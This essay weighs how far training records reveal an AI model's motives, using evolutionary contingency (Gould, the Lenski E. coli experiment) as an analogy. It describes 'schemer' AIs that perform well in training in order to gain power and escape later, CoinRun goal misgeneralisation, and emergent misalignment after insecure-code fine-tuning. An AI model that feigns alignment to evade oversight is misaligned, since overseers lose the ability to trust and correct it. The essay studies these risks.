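Buller argues in his Scientific American article that even if we knew exactly which problems our ancestors faced, we could infer little about the mental mechanisms that solved them. Selection preserves modifications to existing traits, so the outcome depends on what those traits were and how they could change.

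Buller and Buss disagree about human mating, for example. Buss thinks people have a single set of adaptations that unconsciously weighs the reproductive benefits of an affair against its costs. Buller thinks lust is an ancient mechanism, that pair bonding evolved later on top of it, and that the two conflict. Both accounts fit ancestors who gained from lasting partnerships and sometimes from affairs, but they attribute different motives to people today.

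The philosopher Rellihan (2012) argues that even if selection produced the mind, we can infer a mechanism from a selection pressure only if such pressures determine the course of evolution, a position he calls strong adaptationism. That would require heritable variation to be copious, small in extent and unbiased in direction, and he thinks early human populations probably did not meet these conditions.

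If two designs solve a problem equally well, but mutations that lead to one are ten times as common as mutations that lead to the other, that design will appear and spread first about 10 times out of 11. Someone who knew only the problem would have no way to predict this.

AI developers have part of what Buller says is missing, since they can examine checkpoints saved before each later stage of training. Rellihan's objection is harder to answer, because a learning algorithm also produces some solutions more readily than others.

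### Inductive bias and the coin at the end of the level

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a learner's inductive bias roughly as whatever makes it prioritise one solution over another, other than the observed data. The network's design, its starting weights and the rule for updating them can all contribute. If a learner behaved like an ideal statistician, the bias would enter as the odds before training:

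odds of A against B after training = (fit of A / fit of B) × odds of A against B before training

Here the fit of a solution is the probability it gives to the training data. When solutions A and B fit equally well, the ratio of their fits is 1, so the data leave the odds between them unchanged. Gradient descent need not follow this rule exactly, but the rule shows why more data of the same kind may not help distinguish A from B.

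In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to play well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

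A complete record of this training would contain every level, move and reward. It would also contain the reward rule, which concerned only the coin, so a reader would probably have predicted the wrong motive. Every level was consistent with both "go right" and "get the coin", and a million more such levels would not have distinguished the two. When the researchers trained agents with the coin elsewhere in a small share of levels, the agents missed it much less often.

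### Counting the motives that fit

Carlsmith's report concerns a more dangerous version of the same ambiguity. He calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The forum essay on behavioural selection lists this system, which has an almost arbitrary long-term goal, among its three predictions.

The counting argument for expecting schemers holds that more schemers than non-schemers would score highly in training, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific motive to score highly, such as wanting the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want a future full of paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these could give it a reason to score well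 now and gain power later.

Carlsmith does not accept this strict version. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model, whereas

probability of a class of motives ∝ number of motives in the class × average weight of each

where the weight is how readily training produces that motive. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the numbers are a poor guide. He also points out how much selection a long training run can apply. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities. Then 100 steps would be enough to cancel the difference, and Pythia's training had 143,000.

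Those steps would help only if something in training distinguished schemers from the rest. In CoinRun nothing distinguished the two motives, so no number of steps would have helped. Carlsmith thinks training might distinguish schemers, because they have to spend effort planning and looking for chances to escape, which could lower their scores.

Joe Carlsmith is swayed by what he calls the hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is strong reason to think training will prevent it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that understands its own situation, pursues goals coherently, is somewhat better than humans, and has gone through pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied tasks.

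Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about a network that was trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition and learned to solve new problems. There are 100 million four-digit addition problems, and the number of possible functions that answer the 992 correctly has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on the other problems, so by counting, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and learn nothing general.

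Ordinary training tends to avoid bad solutions even though networks can represent them. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but failed on new data. They found many close to the network that ordinary training produced. These networks scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50, while the ordinarily trained one scored 98.5 per cent.

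Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes. If the options are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives any event a probability of 50 per cent.

The addition example shows that a learner's bias can outweigh an enormous difference in numbers, but not that the bias works against schemers. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, but the CoinRun agent generalised its skill at the game and not the motive its trainers intended. A schemer would also pursue one goal during and after training, so it is unclear that a bias against memorising would make schemers less likely. Counting is a poor way to estimate the probability of schemers,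 so the estimate should rest on evidence about the bias.

### Whether there is a definite motive to find

Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a definite goal underneath its behaviour. They think a model learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and that people may describe the result as pursuit of a goal. They discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies could be aiming at flies or at little black dots, and since the black dots around frogs were usually flies, evolution could not have selected for one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that representations are always fuzzy, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

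If Belrose and Pope are right, some questions about an AI's motive have no answer, however good the record. But whether an AI learned "go right" or "get the coin" does have an answer, because the two motives produce different behaviour once the coin moves. Developers release models into many situations that training did not include, and Belrose and Pope agree that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate there.

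### A bias towards simplicity

People most often describe a network's bias, in general terms, as a bias towards simple solutions. Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "simple", one for solutions that could be written as a short computer program and the other for solutions that the network can store in few of its weights. The second sense gives a clear reason for a bias, since the network can use weights that one task does not need to improve its performance on another.

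Carlsmith also cites experiments by Chris Mingard and others that suggest a bias toward simple functions exists before training starts. Networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complex ones, at least for small networks whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. Carlsmith had not examined this work in depth, and he doubts that it carries over fully to goals. A preference for simple theories helps a learner because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there is no true goal for it to discover.

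People have used simplicity to argue for opposite conclusions. Some think it favours schemers, because a schemer can have any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope think that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. That would count against schemers, which have to behave very differently when they notice a subtle sign that they could escape. CoinRun shows how easily people can find such explanations once they know the result. The agent learned to run right, which may seem simpler than recognising a coin. But if it had gone for the coin, people could have said that a single bright object is a simpler target than a direction.

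### Characters learned in pretraining

A language model starts post-training with biases that include everything it learned from predicting text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting a story, speech or forum argument requires a model of the person behind the words. They propose that post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character.

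They think networks are biased towards this outcome because adapting an existing ability is easier than building one from nothing. They compare this to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution adapted for different uses from one ancestral set of bones. Buller makes the same point about the mind. For a language model, however, researchers can examine the ancestral form.

Some of the evidence comes from what models write. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words that implied it had a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that any part of post-training rewarded this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Because the opening words already implied a secret goal,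 the test shows where the model gets its idea of a plausible goal for an AI, but not that the model had such a goal.

Other evidence comes from a direction that researchers found in some models' internal activations, which separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in versions of those models that had only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that existing methods may be better at finding features that survive from pretraining than features that post-training creates, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

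Some model behaviour is hard to explain as that of a human-like character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain meaningless strings of text can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network's limited ability to play the character. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any counterexample can be explained as a failure to play the character well.

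A coin-flip test is harder for the theory to explain. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. The base model showed no such preference. Since the model was continuing the user's message, post-training had apparently affected more than the Assistant's own words.

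Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They note that networks can learn chess and Go from random weights, with no characters to draw on, and they expect that much more post-training could give language models goals that don't come from a character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not notice the theory becoming less useful.

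### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If post-training mostly modifies what pretraining produced, then when two models go through the same fine-tuning, each should still resemble its own pretrained version. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), such as the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate.

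Each bias score, from −1 to 1, is based on the difference between a model's answers to a neutral question and a slanted version of it. For example, the model was asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without 74 per cent being mentioned first.

Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models, OLMo with 7 billion weights and T5 with 11 billion, and the fine-tuning dataset that belonged to each. They fine-tuned both models on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. They then tested whether the models' scores grouped better by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data. Their main measure, the silhouette score, compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A value of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means no separation.

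| How the researchers grouped the models | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, many scores per bias |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best on both measures. Grouping by fine-tuning data did better than chance only on the more detailed measure. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

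Even 0.104 is a weak separation, so a model's pretraining only loosely predicts its pattern of biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small addition to the weights, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change. The biases are also errors of judgement, not motives. Still, someone with only the fine-tuning records would have missed the larger influence on these models' biases.

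### Small datasets with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model far more than one would expect from its data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time.

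One person could read the dataset in a few weeks, and nothing in it was about enslaving anyone. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model. It did not arise when the code was secure or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who later produced the same effect in much smaller models, report that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The survey covered only one experiment, and researchers are more likely to publish surprising results than expected ones, so it does not measure how often experts are wrong about fine-tuning in general.

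The persona selection model explains the result by what sort of character would write such code unprompted. Marks and colleagues discuss a strong version of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating beliefs on evidence, though they think this version goes somewhat beyond what experiments support. The table applies it to three characters, using invented numbers. The last column assumes that all three would be equally likely to write insecure code if a user asked for it.

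| Character | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Share before fine-tuning | After 1 example | After 5 examples | After 5 examples the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 90% | 14% | about 0% | 90% |
| Careless | 50% | 9% | 71% | 32% | 9% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 14% | 68% | 1% |

The last column corresponds to a real technique called inoculation prompting. When researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the user's message to request it, the model does not become broadly misaligned. Harmless data can also affect behavior beyond what was trained. Models trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s.

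The explanation accounts for the direction of the change but not its size. If the careless character also wrote insecure code 90 per cent of the time, the probability of the malicious one would never exceed 10 per cent, however many examples the model saw. Nobody knows the real values for GPT-4o. Writers had described language models as simulators of characters since at least 2022, so forecasters could have used the idea. Marks and colleagues, however, applied it to emergent misalignment after the results were known.

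The robustness of the effect is also disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment but finds that the result depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to reverse the damage almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. No internal measurement reliably predicted when misalignment would begin.

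*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with nearly the same rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in very different ways. The measured rate also depends on which AI system judges the answers and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Fine-tuning may also simply have made a model less competent. These findings weaken the claim that a small dataset gives a model a stable harmful motive. They also make prediction harder, because someone reading the dataset would have to know that response length mattered as well as content.

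### Predicting a bias before training

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such a predictor presumably has to learn first from models that researchers have already fine-tuned, so it is better suited to forecasting results of a known kind than to discovering new kinds.

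They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to see whether the model could learn the same task without becoming as misaligned. They found no strong example of a run that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned. The bias towards broad misalignment therefore seems to have been fairly stable for that dataset, and it has to be stable for us to predict it.

The persona selection model allows rough predictions without such measurements. A developer can ask what kind of person would give the answers in a dataset, and expect training to make the AI more like that person. This might have helped OpenAI foresee that rewarding playful answers could change the AI's manner elsewhere, but probably not that it would write about goblins. To test the method's reliability, researchers would have to record its predictions before fine-tuning on many datasets, including dull ones.

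Theory is less helpful for the biases that come from a network's design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, changed only the activation functions of small language models. These are the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. They tuned replacement curves, described by 128 numbers, on one kind of text, then froze them and trained new models on the same or another kind. Curves tuned on mathematics usually made models worse at ordinary language, while curves tuned on language still worked reasonably well for mathematics.

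The choice of curves mattered even when the researchers froze nearly all the weights of a four-layer network at their random starting values and trained only the token input and output layers. Accuracy on mathematics questions was 22.3 per cent with standard curves and 39.5 per cent with tuned ones. The models were small, with 40 to 120 million weights, and the experiments measured prediction and accuracy, not motives.

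A complete training record would include those 128 numbers, but a developer could not tell from them what the network would learn easily. Teney and colleagues write that "we lack descriptors" precise enough to compare architectures without testing them, and that general ideas such as simplicity are too coarse to distinguish one activation function from another. Matching a design to a dataset still takes mostly trial and error, and they trained more than 6,000 models for their own study.

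## Replaying evolution: whether the same pressures would produce the same traits

Teney and colleagues had to train thousands of models because no theory predicted what a given design would learn. Biologists face a similar question about whether the same selection pressures would produce the same traits if evolution ran again. If they would not, a complete list of the pressures on our ancestors would not settle which motives they evolved.

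### Gould's tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this question famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit that preserves animals from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Only a few of the many kinds of animal from that time left descendants. *Pikaia* may have been an ancestor of the vertebrates, while *Opabinia* and *Wiwaxia* died out.

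Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life, erasing what had happened and letting it run again. If the survivors were better adapted than the rest, they would win every time. If they had won something like a lottery among equally good designs, a replay might end with descendants of *Opabinia* and no vertebrates. Gould believed chance and history mattered enough to change the outcome. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, quote his doubt that, in a million replays, "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Gould regretted that nobody could perform the experiment.

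### Two meanings of contingency

Gould called evolution contingent but never formally defined the word. The philosopher John Beatty separates two meanings in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). In the first, unpredictability, evolution can lead from the same starting point to different outcomes because mutations occur at random and in no fixed order. In the second, causal dependence, the outcome depends on what came before. For example, whales and fish both lack legs for similar reasons, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises.

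Dependence on the starting point and unpredictability can occur separately. Suppose a tray has two hollows with a ridge between them. A marble released on the left of the ridge always rolls into the left hollow, and one released on the right always rolls into the right hollow. Its final position depends on where it started, but releasing it from the same spot always gives the same result. If somebody shakes the tray hard before the marble settles, the marble may end up in either hollow wherever it started, so its final position is unpredictable but does not depend on the starting point.

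If the same pressures acting on the same ancestral mind would always produce the same traits, someone inferring a motive from those pressures also needs to know what that mind was like, as Buller argues. With that knowledge, they could work out the result. If the result depends on chance, knowing the ancestral mind would not help, and they would need a record of which mutations happened to occur and spread. Gould thought that both kinds of contingency, on the starting point and on chance, were common.

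### The case from convergence

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist who worked on the Burgess Shale, suggested in 1985 that if the clock were turned back, wiwaxids might have succeeded in place of molluscs. He later became the best-known opponent of Gould's conclusion, citing convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar features.

The classic example of separate lineages evolving the same trait is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light at the back of a chamber. Vertebrates evolved one separately from octopuses and squid. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds the warnowiids, single-celled organisms that also have a camera eye. He argues that the dinosaur group that includes birds evolved flight at least twice and perhaps four times. A single-celled parasite that lives in the gut of a marine worm has evolved the form of a tapeworm, with attachment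 structures and segments.

Conway Morris argues that few designs work, so lineages with very different histories keep arriving at the same ones. He also thinks the materials for complex traits tend to exist long before the traits do. Acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells, occurs in the growing tips of bamboo at up to 80 times its concentration in rat brain. Bacteria have evolved their own version of the sodium channels that nerves use. An animal nervous system therefore needed fewer lucky steps than it might seem to. He extends the argument to cognition, citing crows and their relatives, and concludes that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability".

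He does not think the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs changed this. In a newspaper article, *Life*, he argues that an ice age would have begun to favour warm-blooded mammals and birds about 20 million years later anyway, so mass extinctions "only postpone, they cannot cancel".

If Conway Morris is right, the same pressures would produce the same traits from different starting points. Researchers who knew the problems our ancestors faced could then infer the solutions without knowing much else.

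### Lineages that did not converge

To judge how likely a case of convergence was, biologists need to know how many lineages faced the same conditions, including those that evolved something else. Blount and colleagues call this number the denominator. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times in mammals. If six lineages faced the conditions that favoured them, sabre teeth were the usual result. If 500 did, the rate was 1 per cent. Blount and colleagues also list animals whose way of life evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins, the group that includes humans. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and no close copies of the missing mammals evolved there. Its animals included flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages on the ground.

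Lineages can also solve the same problem by different means. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find and extract grubs from dead wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long flexible finger. They have converged on a way of life but not on a mechanism, and mechanism is the relevant comparison here because motives are mechanisms.

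Close relatives evolve similar traits more often than distant ones do. Beatty describes the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, but each island has its own short-legged species that lives on twigs and longer-legged species that lives on tree trunks and the ground. These lizards began with similar bodies that developed in similar ways. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that separate species of animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

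### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have since performed small versions of Gould's experiment. The longest began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a flask of fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the sugar runs out. They freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later. The bacteria have now passed 80,000 generations.

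The table summarises what the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues reports for the first 65,000.

| Trait | Result across the twelve populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness in the flasks | Rose greatly in all, to similar but not identical levels |
| Cell size | Increased in all |
| Mutated genes | Many of the same genes, but rarely the same change in the DNA |
| Mutation rate | Rose sharply in six |
| Fitness on other foods | Varied considerably |
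| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | Evolved in one |

The bacterial populations came to do about equally well in the flasks where they evolved, but they diverged in how they achieved this and responded differently to other foods. The CoinRun agents pose a similar problem, because their training record fitted two motives that led to different behavior only once the coin moved.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty remains when the pressures are known. All twelve populations had the same food, temperature and daily dilution. Someone who knew these conditions, and learned from the other populations how often each trait evolves, could confidently predict larger cells. They could give citrate use only a 1 in 12 chance, which leaves about 0.41 bits of uncertainty, however precisely they measured the conditions.

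Differences that arise from populations' separate histories do not always last. After 2,000 generations, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations and grew them on a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness varied widely at first, but most of the differences had disappeared after 1,000 generations on maltose.

### Restarting from frozen samples

*E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present. The flasks contain about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, the sugar the bacteria live on, so a mutant that could use citrate would have a large supply of food to itself. Such a mutant appeared in one population after about 31,500 generations, and its descendants dominated that population by about 33,000 generations.

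The trait might have been delayed because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have arisen at any time in any population, or because it needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in this one. Restarting evolution from earlier points can help distinguish these explanations, because later starting points should produce the trait more often only if it depended on earlier mutations.

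To test this, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, as The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reports, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the ancestor produced citrate users at a rate below about 1 in 2.8 trillion cells. They also found none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. The trait evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so at least one earlier mutation had made it more likely.

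Even then, citrate use remained rare. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports a handful of mutants among about 40 trillion cells. Knowing the genome of a bacterium from generation 25,000 would therefore improve a forecast, but citrate use would still be improbable.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) identified the mutation that first allowed growth on citrate. The bacteria had duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) built an active copy of the transporter gene into the ancestor and into 23 strains from before citrate use evolved. In the ancestor it seemed to raise fitness by about 1 per cent, close to the smallest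 difference they could measure. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains, by more than 20 per cent in five of them. In the strain where the trait evolved, the mutation raised fitness by about 2.2 per cent.

Leon and colleagues conclude that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with better mutations for using glucose. If a citrate mutant had a 1 per cent advantage and a competitor had a 10 per cent advantage, the mutant's numbers relative to the competitor's would halve about every eight generations. Some of the glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for a weak new trait to survive. All twelve populations had citrate throughout, so a list of conditions would not have distinguished the one that came to use it from the eleven that did not.

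Strong selection at one moment does not reliably predict the eventual winner either. Blount and colleagues describe replays with two competing lineages from another of the twelve populations. The lineage that eventually won started with lower fitness but was more likely to acquire highly beneficial mutations.

### How far the citrate result reaches

Conway Morris accepts that the mutations behind citrate use depended on luck, and calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* do so with genes on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, so on a wide enough view, life was always going to use citrate.

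This is a good reply to Gould, whose claim concerned the whole history of life. It is less helpful for inferring motives, because evolutionary psychologists want to know what one lineage evolved. Evidence that some species would eventually have evolved jealousy does not show that humans did, or in what form.

Another objection is that the experiment's conditions made citrate use look rarer than it is. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a 2025 letter by Minnich and Hovde, disputes the usual reading of the result. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes an experiment in which scientists changed some of the conditions and obtained citrate users sooner. Blount and colleagues note that isolating further mutants took prolonged and intense selection specifically for citrate use. Both findings can be true, because a trait that seldom evolves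 under weak selection may evolve reliably under strong selection. Researchers can therefore be most confident when inferring the motives that past conditions favoured most heavily.

To see whether the citrate case was typical, Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that evolved under the same conditions usually came to resemble one another in fitness, less so in other traits, and least in their DNA. The longer populations had evolved apart, and the more their environments had differed, the less often selection made them alike again.

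More recent experiments also find that evolution can repeat itself and still depend on history. In 2024, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reported that separate populations often adapted in the same way, even though the value of many mutations depended on which others had come first. That is possible if the earlier mutation nearly always occurs. A 2026 study by Donofrio and colleagues, on the publication list of The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, found that *E. coli*'s susceptibility to antibiotics depends on its evolutionary history, but not on which chemical element had been in short supply.

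### The one human lineage

None of these experiments can show whether a particular human motive was likely to evolve. If a trait evolved in one of twelve populations, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.2 to 38 per cent. For a trait that evolved in the only lineage anyone can observe, the interval runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Even that overstates the evidence, because researchers chose to study motives such as jealousy knowing that humans have them.

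Comparing human societies does not give us more replays of evolution. If people in 1,000 societies feel jealousy because they inherited it from shared ancestors, their jealousy counts as one outcome, just as a trillion bacteria descended from one citrate user count as one. Only lineages that evolved the motive separately would add outcomes. Chimpanzees might help, but not if they inherited the motive from an ancestor they share with us.

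Bacteria may also be a poor model for human ancestors. The twelve populations reproduce asexually and began with no genetic variation, so each could adapt only through its own new mutations. Our ancestors reproduced sexually and already differed genetically. When populations share such variation, selection can favor the same variants in each, which makes repetition more likely. In the few experiments on wild vertebrates so far, guppies without predators and lizards confined to narrow perches responded in fairly repeatable ways. But human ancestors lived in far smaller populations than the bacteria, so chance had more influence on which variants survived. We don't know which of these effects was stronger for any human motive.

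Contingency limits prediction more than explanation. Nobody could have foreseen which flask would produce citrate users, but Lenski's group could explain the trait afterwards because it had kept frozen samples from every stage. We have no frozen human ancestors to revive, and most of the evidence about the selection that shaped the human mind is lost. An AI developer who has kept the checkpoints and the data can rerun the training.

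## Rerunning training: whether the same record produces the same model

A developer can test how much a training record determines by training a second model on it and comparing the two. The data are the same, so any difference between the models has another cause.

### What can change while the data stay the same

A second run may begin from different initial weights or process the documents in a different order. A developer can keep both the same by reusing the random seed.

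Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, as *Verde* (2025) explains. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) as 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for training, adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the partial sums may finish in a different order each time. Programmers can solve this problem by enforcing one order. *Hawkeye* (2026) distinguishes it from a harder problem, in which two types of chip may round the same calculation differently because of their designs.

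Developers can remove most of these differences. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings make training repeatable on one type of machine with one version of the software, but nobody can generally guarantee exactly the same numbers on other chips or versions. It cites researchers who recorded and replayed the random choices, patched the software and reproduced seven models exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as deterministic from end to end.

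An exact rerun tests whether the record is complete. If it reproduces the released weights exactly, the developer has stored everything that shaped them during that run. But because it only produces the same model again, it does not show whether the model's motives were a likely or unlikely result of the data. To find that out, the developer has to rerun training with a different seed.

### How a tiny difference grows

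Rounding errors may be enough to change the model that training produces. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when in training such changes matter. They trained a small image-recognition network up to a chosen step and made two copies. They altered one copy slightly, then trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. To compare the final networks A and B, they mixed the weights in different proportions and checked whether the mixtures did worse than A and B themselves:

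barrier = largest value, over mixing shares α, of error(αA + (1 − α)B) − [α × error(A) + (1 − α) × error(B)]

If the two networks have reached the same solution, a mixture of them works about as well as either one, so the barrier is near zero. A high barrier means training led them to different solutions.

Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change made 0.5 per cent of the way through had much less effect, and after the halfway point only changes a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. Two networks can be equivalent if they have the same units in a different order, but reordering the units did not reduce the barrier. For a network like this, a tiny error in the record of the first few steps could therefore make a rerun reach a different solution.

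Language models did not follow the same pattern. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on two tests of reasoning about text, the version with the most pretraining was the most sensitive to small changes. Longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo models on mathematics. So we cannot assume that longer pretraining makes the outcome of later stages more predictable.

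### Hubinger's two worlds

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on the path each took. If it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger wants to know which is true because it affects how likely training is to produce what Carlsmith calls a schemer.

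Even when path dependence is low, the result of training depends on the learner's inductive bias as well as the data. In one of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to sort two kinds of shape, one always blue and the other always red. When the colours are swapped, the network always sorts by colour. The training data fit both sorting by shape and sorting by colour, but the inductive bias leads to the colour rule each time.

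If path dependence is low, someone inferring motives from a training record needs the data and a good theory of the bias, and can mostly ignore the seed and the order of the documents. Another model trained on the same data would be strong evidence about this one. If path dependence is high, the data give at best the odds of each motive, so they also have to follow the particular run. Tests on a half-trained model would then be more informative, because traits that appear early would tend to last.

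Information theory can express the difference. Let D stand for the data and settings, and Z for the seed and the rounding. Then

U(M | D) = I(M; Z | D) + U(M | D, Z)

If training is exactly repeatable, D and Z together determine the weights, so the last term is zero for any motive that the weights determine. In this strict sense a complete record is enough to identify the motive, but only for someone who runs the program and examines the result. Someone who only reads the record is left with U(M | D), even with a perfect theory of training. Rerunning training with different seeds shows how large U(M | D) is, and it is close to zero if training has low path dependence.

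Hubinger gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites copies of BERT that performed very differently on new tasks after researchers fine-tuned them on the same data. He also cites reinforcement learning, where the same set-up sometimes works and sometimes teaches the system almost nothing. For low path dependence, he cites "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic seems to learn nothing general for a long time and then settles on the exact method. He also cites Mingard's research, which found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random weights that happen to fit the data would produce it. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought both were plausible and allowed for a continuum between them.

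### Results that repeat

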